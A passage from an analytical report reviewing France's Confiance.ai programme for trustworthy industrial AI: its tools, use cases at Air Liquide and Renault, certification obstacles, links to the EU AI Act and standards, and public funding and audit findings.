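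Confiance.ai could develop such methods but not make them official. Terrier said the Commission was relying on standards to put its regulation into practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, in which the CEA took part, write these standards. At the launch, the partners announced closer cooperation with Germany on standards and a complementary programme being prepared with Quebec.

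## July 2021 to 2026: results compared with the founding aims

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA, a few months short of its planned four years. Its partners had promised an open platform of tools under French control, progress towards certification and a technical framework for European law. They published dozens of tools, and at least one went into service, but the results they announced in March 2024 did not include a certified AI component.

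### Tools

By October 2021 the partners had tried about 20 components and methods on six use cases, which they listed in the press release *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021):

- interpreting scenes filmed by a camera
- inspecting welds from images
- forecasting demand for liquid air
- interpreting aerial photographs
- visual checks in industry
- preventing collisions involving unmanned aircraft

Not all of these are critical systems. A wrong forecast of demand for liquid air would normally cost money and endanger nobody.

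The partners also looked for technology from smaller companies. Their representatives chose 12 of 44 candidates, and the 12 joined in January 2022 (*Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates de son appel*, 2021). They judged each proposal on its quality and relevance, the constraints on carrying it out, the resources committed and the funding requested. The 12 companies shared €1.2 million, an average of €100,000 each. That average would pay for about eight months of one person's work at the programme's average cost, so most can have done little more than adapt products they already had. Kereval brought a way of testing models without seeing inside them, and OKTAL-SE brought software that simulates sensor images.

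Quantmetry, a consultancy, brought MAPIE to the programme. MAPIE is an open-source library that puts a margin of error around a prediction. Suppose a model forecasts daily demand for liquid air, and engineers compare its forecasts with actual demand on 99 days outside its training data. If the 90th smallest error is four tonnes, a new forecast of 50 tonnes becomes a range of 46 to 54 tonnes, which should contain the true figure at least 90% of the time. The method works for any kind of model, but only if the new days resemble those 99 days.

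In the main release, on 7 March 2024, the partners opened their method to outside engineers and researchers, with a catalogue of more than 60 software components, 30 of them developed within the programme, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). The Cour des comptes, in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), counted more than 100 components online, at varying levels of maturity. Some were still at an early stage. IRT SystemX puts TADkit, which combines more than ten anomaly-detection methods for sensor readings, at technological maturity level 3. On the usual nine-level scale, that means an experimental proof of concept, well short of readiness for the critical industrial systems the partners had aimed for at the launch.

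### Counting gas bottles at night

Air Liquide uses cameras and a machine-learning model to count gas bottles stored outdoors. It had trained the model mostly on images taken in sunshine, and the counts were noticeably less accurate at night and in bad weather. Air Liquide could have retrained the model on labelled images of bottles in snow, rain and darkness, but it would have needed many such images, which are scarce, and would have had to test the model again.

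IRT SystemX built a library called NeuralDE that changes images before they reach the original model, so the model needs no retraining. It removes raindrops and snowflakes and makes night scenes look like day. IRT SystemX reports that NeuralDE halved the counting error at night and brought precision above 98%. Air Liquide put the library into production. If the 98% is the share of bottles counted correctly at night, the error fell from roughly 4% to 2%.

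That result is useful, but a wrong stock count doesn't endanger anyone. In a critical system, engineers would also need evidence that the conversion is reliable, because a generative model that turns night images into daytime ones can add a plausible object or erase a real one. If it erased a pedestrian, the detector processing the converted image could not find that person, however thoroughly engineers had tested it.

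Renault's case was more closely related to safety. The company had a system for checking welds on vehicle frames and had already shown it was feasible, but quality managers hesitated to use it at stations where an operator inspected the welds, especially the critical ones. The partners evaluated the system's robustness, explanations and monitoring in the first complete trial of their method. CEA-List does not report error rates for this case or what the managers decided.

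### Use outside the founding companies

There is little evidence that other companies have adopted the tools. The best comes from the train maker Alstom, which was not a founding partner. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, its engineers Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) use the programme's weld inspection to explain what an operating domain is. Experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30° either way) and displacement of the part (up to 5 mm). The engineers also refer to the programme's system definitions, but they do not report using its software.

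By March 2024, Confiance.ai had worked for more than a year with its Quebec counterpart, Confiance IA. A specialised master's degree in trustworthy AI, designed with the engineering school CentraleSupélec, took its first 12 students that September.

### Certification

Rail companies still use AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. Rail standards grade safety functions by integrity level. At level 4, the strictest, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in AI models. These figures measure different things, but a model that makes one decision a second and gets 99% of them right makes 36 mistakes an hour. Designers can reduce the effect of these mistakes by waiting until the model gives the same result for several images, but this helps less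 than it might seem because whatever causes a mistake in one image is usually still there in the next.

The Alstom engineers want more work on robustness, explanation and operating domains, all of which Confiance.ai had studied. One method they recommend limits how fast a network's output can change. For a given image, let *m* be the gap between the scores of the top answer and the runner-up. If engineers build the network so that altering the image changes this gap by at most *K* times the size of the alteration, no alteration smaller than *m*/*K* can change the answer. When *m*/*K* is too small, the system can pass the image to a person or a slower method. Like other proofs of local robustness, this one does not show that the original answer was right.

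Explainability is further behind. Common tools estimate which inputs mattered most after a model has produced its output, and they can misrepresent how the model works when inputs are correlated. For safety work, the Alstom engineers trust only models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. The 2018 Villani report warned that such models generally perform worse.

The label planned with the German association VDE made little visible progress. In March 2024, CEA-List still described it as a future label. After the programme ended, ActuIA reported plans to contribute to a European labelling scheme through a group called the AI Trust Alliance. This wider scheme seems to have replaced the Franco-German project.

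Neither CEA-List's account of the results nor the later one by the Cour des comptes mentions an AI component that an authority has certified using the programme's methods. The founding companies are still well placed to bring those methods into aviation rules. Thales and Airbus jointly chair the EUROCAE group preparing guidelines for certifying AI, and Thales' *Maîtriser l'IA de confiance* adopts a development cycle published by Confiance.ai. In the first half of the cycle, engineers define the operating domain, prepare the data, and train and verify the model on development computers. In the second half, they install the model on the hardware of the vehicle or aircraft and verify it again, which should catch errors introduced when they shrink a network to fit a small processor.

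### European law

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, three months before Confiance.ai ended. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the supporting standards were late.

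The delay mattered because the Act gives standards legal effect. If a manufacturer follows a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A method published by a consortium has no such effect. In 2024 the partners hoped to make their method a worldwide "de facto standard", which would depend on companies choosing to use it.

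Chiaroni had promised a technical framework for the law, and the programme produced much of the content for one, including definitions, procedures and tests. It was less clear how much of this had entered the official standards. IRT SystemX takes part in committees at ISO, AFNOR and the European standards bodies, and says it has a key role in developing European standards for AI components. But in November 2025 the Cour des comptes was still asking how France could influence standards bodies and bring public and private interests together.

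Lefebvre Renard and colleagues found in 2026 that the Act and the existing standards did not yet provide clear guidelines for safety-critical AI in rail. An international technical report from 2024 offers interim advice on AI in safety functions, while a more detailed specification is still in preparation. Even a manufacturer that had followed all of Confiance.ai's method could not be sure that its evidence would be enough.

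### French industrial sovereignty

The partners had promised a platform under French control, then made many of its components open source. Companies in any country can use these components, so the platform is sovereign only in the sense that French manufacturers do not depend on a foreign supplier. In October 2021 the partners also said they would bring in about a dozen French start-ups and small firms, but one of the 12 they chose, AI Redefined, was based in Montreal.

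By the end of the programme, its aim had become European. IRT SystemX and large industrial companies founded the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain the method and tools and spread their use. The partners had at first planned a foundation. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* presents the association as the standard-bearer of a "third way" for AI and of European autonomy. Regulators and certification bodies may join, which could make up for their absence from Confiance.ai's founding consortium.

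It is hard to establish whether any of this has won French companies more business. The Ministère de l’Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2021) set a target of 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025, but its list of targets includes no market share for trustworthy AI. For the two fields together, it set a target of three or four shared software platforms of European scope.

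Some indirect evidence suggests that better testing would help sales. Under another scheme, the AI Challenges, companies and public bodies sponsored AI projects to meet their own needs but adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The Cour des comptes reports that the ministry's enterprise directorate linked this to the lack of rigorous robustness tests.

### The state after the launch

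In December 2021 the partners said that the programme's €30 million of public money came from the PIA. By March 2024 they attributed it to France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that had absorbed the fourth PIA. President Macron announced France 2030 in October 2021, nine months after work on Confiance.ai began, although Bruno Bonnell, who headed the SGPI, said that the plan had invested in the programme that year. The SGPI steered both the PIA and France 2030, so responsibility stayed in the same office.

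In November 2021, the Ministère de l’Économie planned more spending on trustworthy AI for the second phase of the AI strategy. It budgeted €111 million of national public money and expected €105 million from companies and €10 million from European funds.

Chiaroni was still directing the AI Grand Défi in October 2021. He had started in March 2019 and could serve no more than five years, so his term should have ended by March 2024. That month, Bonnell and Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator, commented on the programme's results on behalf of the state.

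The Cour des comptes found that both AI Grands Défis lost momentum when their directors left, and that the state did not fully track the funding and results afterwards. Confiance.ai was probably less affected than the challenge as a whole, because IRT SystemX was running it and its partners had agreed on a four-year plan. The links between design, evaluation and standards depended more on the director.

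The auditors also struggled to establish how much the state had spent. The state had planned €390 million for the economic part of the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly for the Grands Défis and the AI Challenges. The auditors estimated that it had committed only €114 million, while the ministry had published a figure of €290 million in 2021. They said such gaps arose mostly because officials could not easily tell how much general innovation funding belonged to the AI strategy. More than 20 bodies were directly involved in running the strategy, and the government launched the second and third phases without thoroughly evaluating the earlier work.

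The auditors were more positive about trustworthy AI itself, where they considered progress real and placed France at the forefront of several European and international efforts. France coordinates TestAI, a project that is preparing European facilities for checking compliance with the AI Act. It has also created Inesia, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that brings together existing public bodies, including the LNE testing laboratory. The state planned €36 million for this work but had committed none of it by 30 June 2025. The auditors called for a general secretariat to run AI policy across ministries by the end of 2025, a full evaluation of past results and an international strategy for trustworthy AI.

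In March 2024 Bonnell, speaking for the government, called Confiance.ai's results significant and said they helped to restore a climate of trust. The auditors cite a poll from February 2025 in which 64% of French respondents had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% in Germany and 50% in Italy. The poll is weak evidence against the programme, because few members of the public will ever hear of technical tools such as one for inspecting welds. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the findings of the auditors' report with the government's announcements.

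### General-purpose models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Confiance.ai began. In April 2023, *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, a paper by Milo Rignell for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, counted the AI Grand Défi among France's strengths in safety engineering. It nevertheless called for a separate project on safe general-purpose AI with a budget of €100 million, more than twice that of Confiance.ai. Rignell argued that companies could not prevent their chatbots from making factual errors or giving violent and biased answers. He also wanted a research centre on human preferences and how to specify them for such systems, a subject he considered almost unexplored.

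Confiance.ai's method was poorly suited to generative AI. Experts could describe acceptable images of a weld with a few limits on brightness, rotation and position, but nobody can draw up a comparable list for a chatbot, because users may type anything and it is often unclear what a correct answer would be. In March 2024 the partners named generative AI as a subject for new projects, along with cybersecurity and models that combine learning with physical knowledge.

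The narrower focus was still justified, because carmakers and aircraft manufacturers need small, fast models that do one task, and must show that these work before anyone's life depends on them. The Alstom engineers' list of unsolved problems in 2026 is close to the one the partners drew up in 2020, so chatbots had not made that work unnecessary. A manufacturer would need similar evidence to put a general-purpose model in control of a train.

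Such models can also affect critical systems without being installed in them. Thales describes engineers using AI tools to write requirements, tests and code, and considers a standard way of qualifying these tools crucial. Without one, an AI tool's error could end up in conventional software, which authorities already know how to certify.
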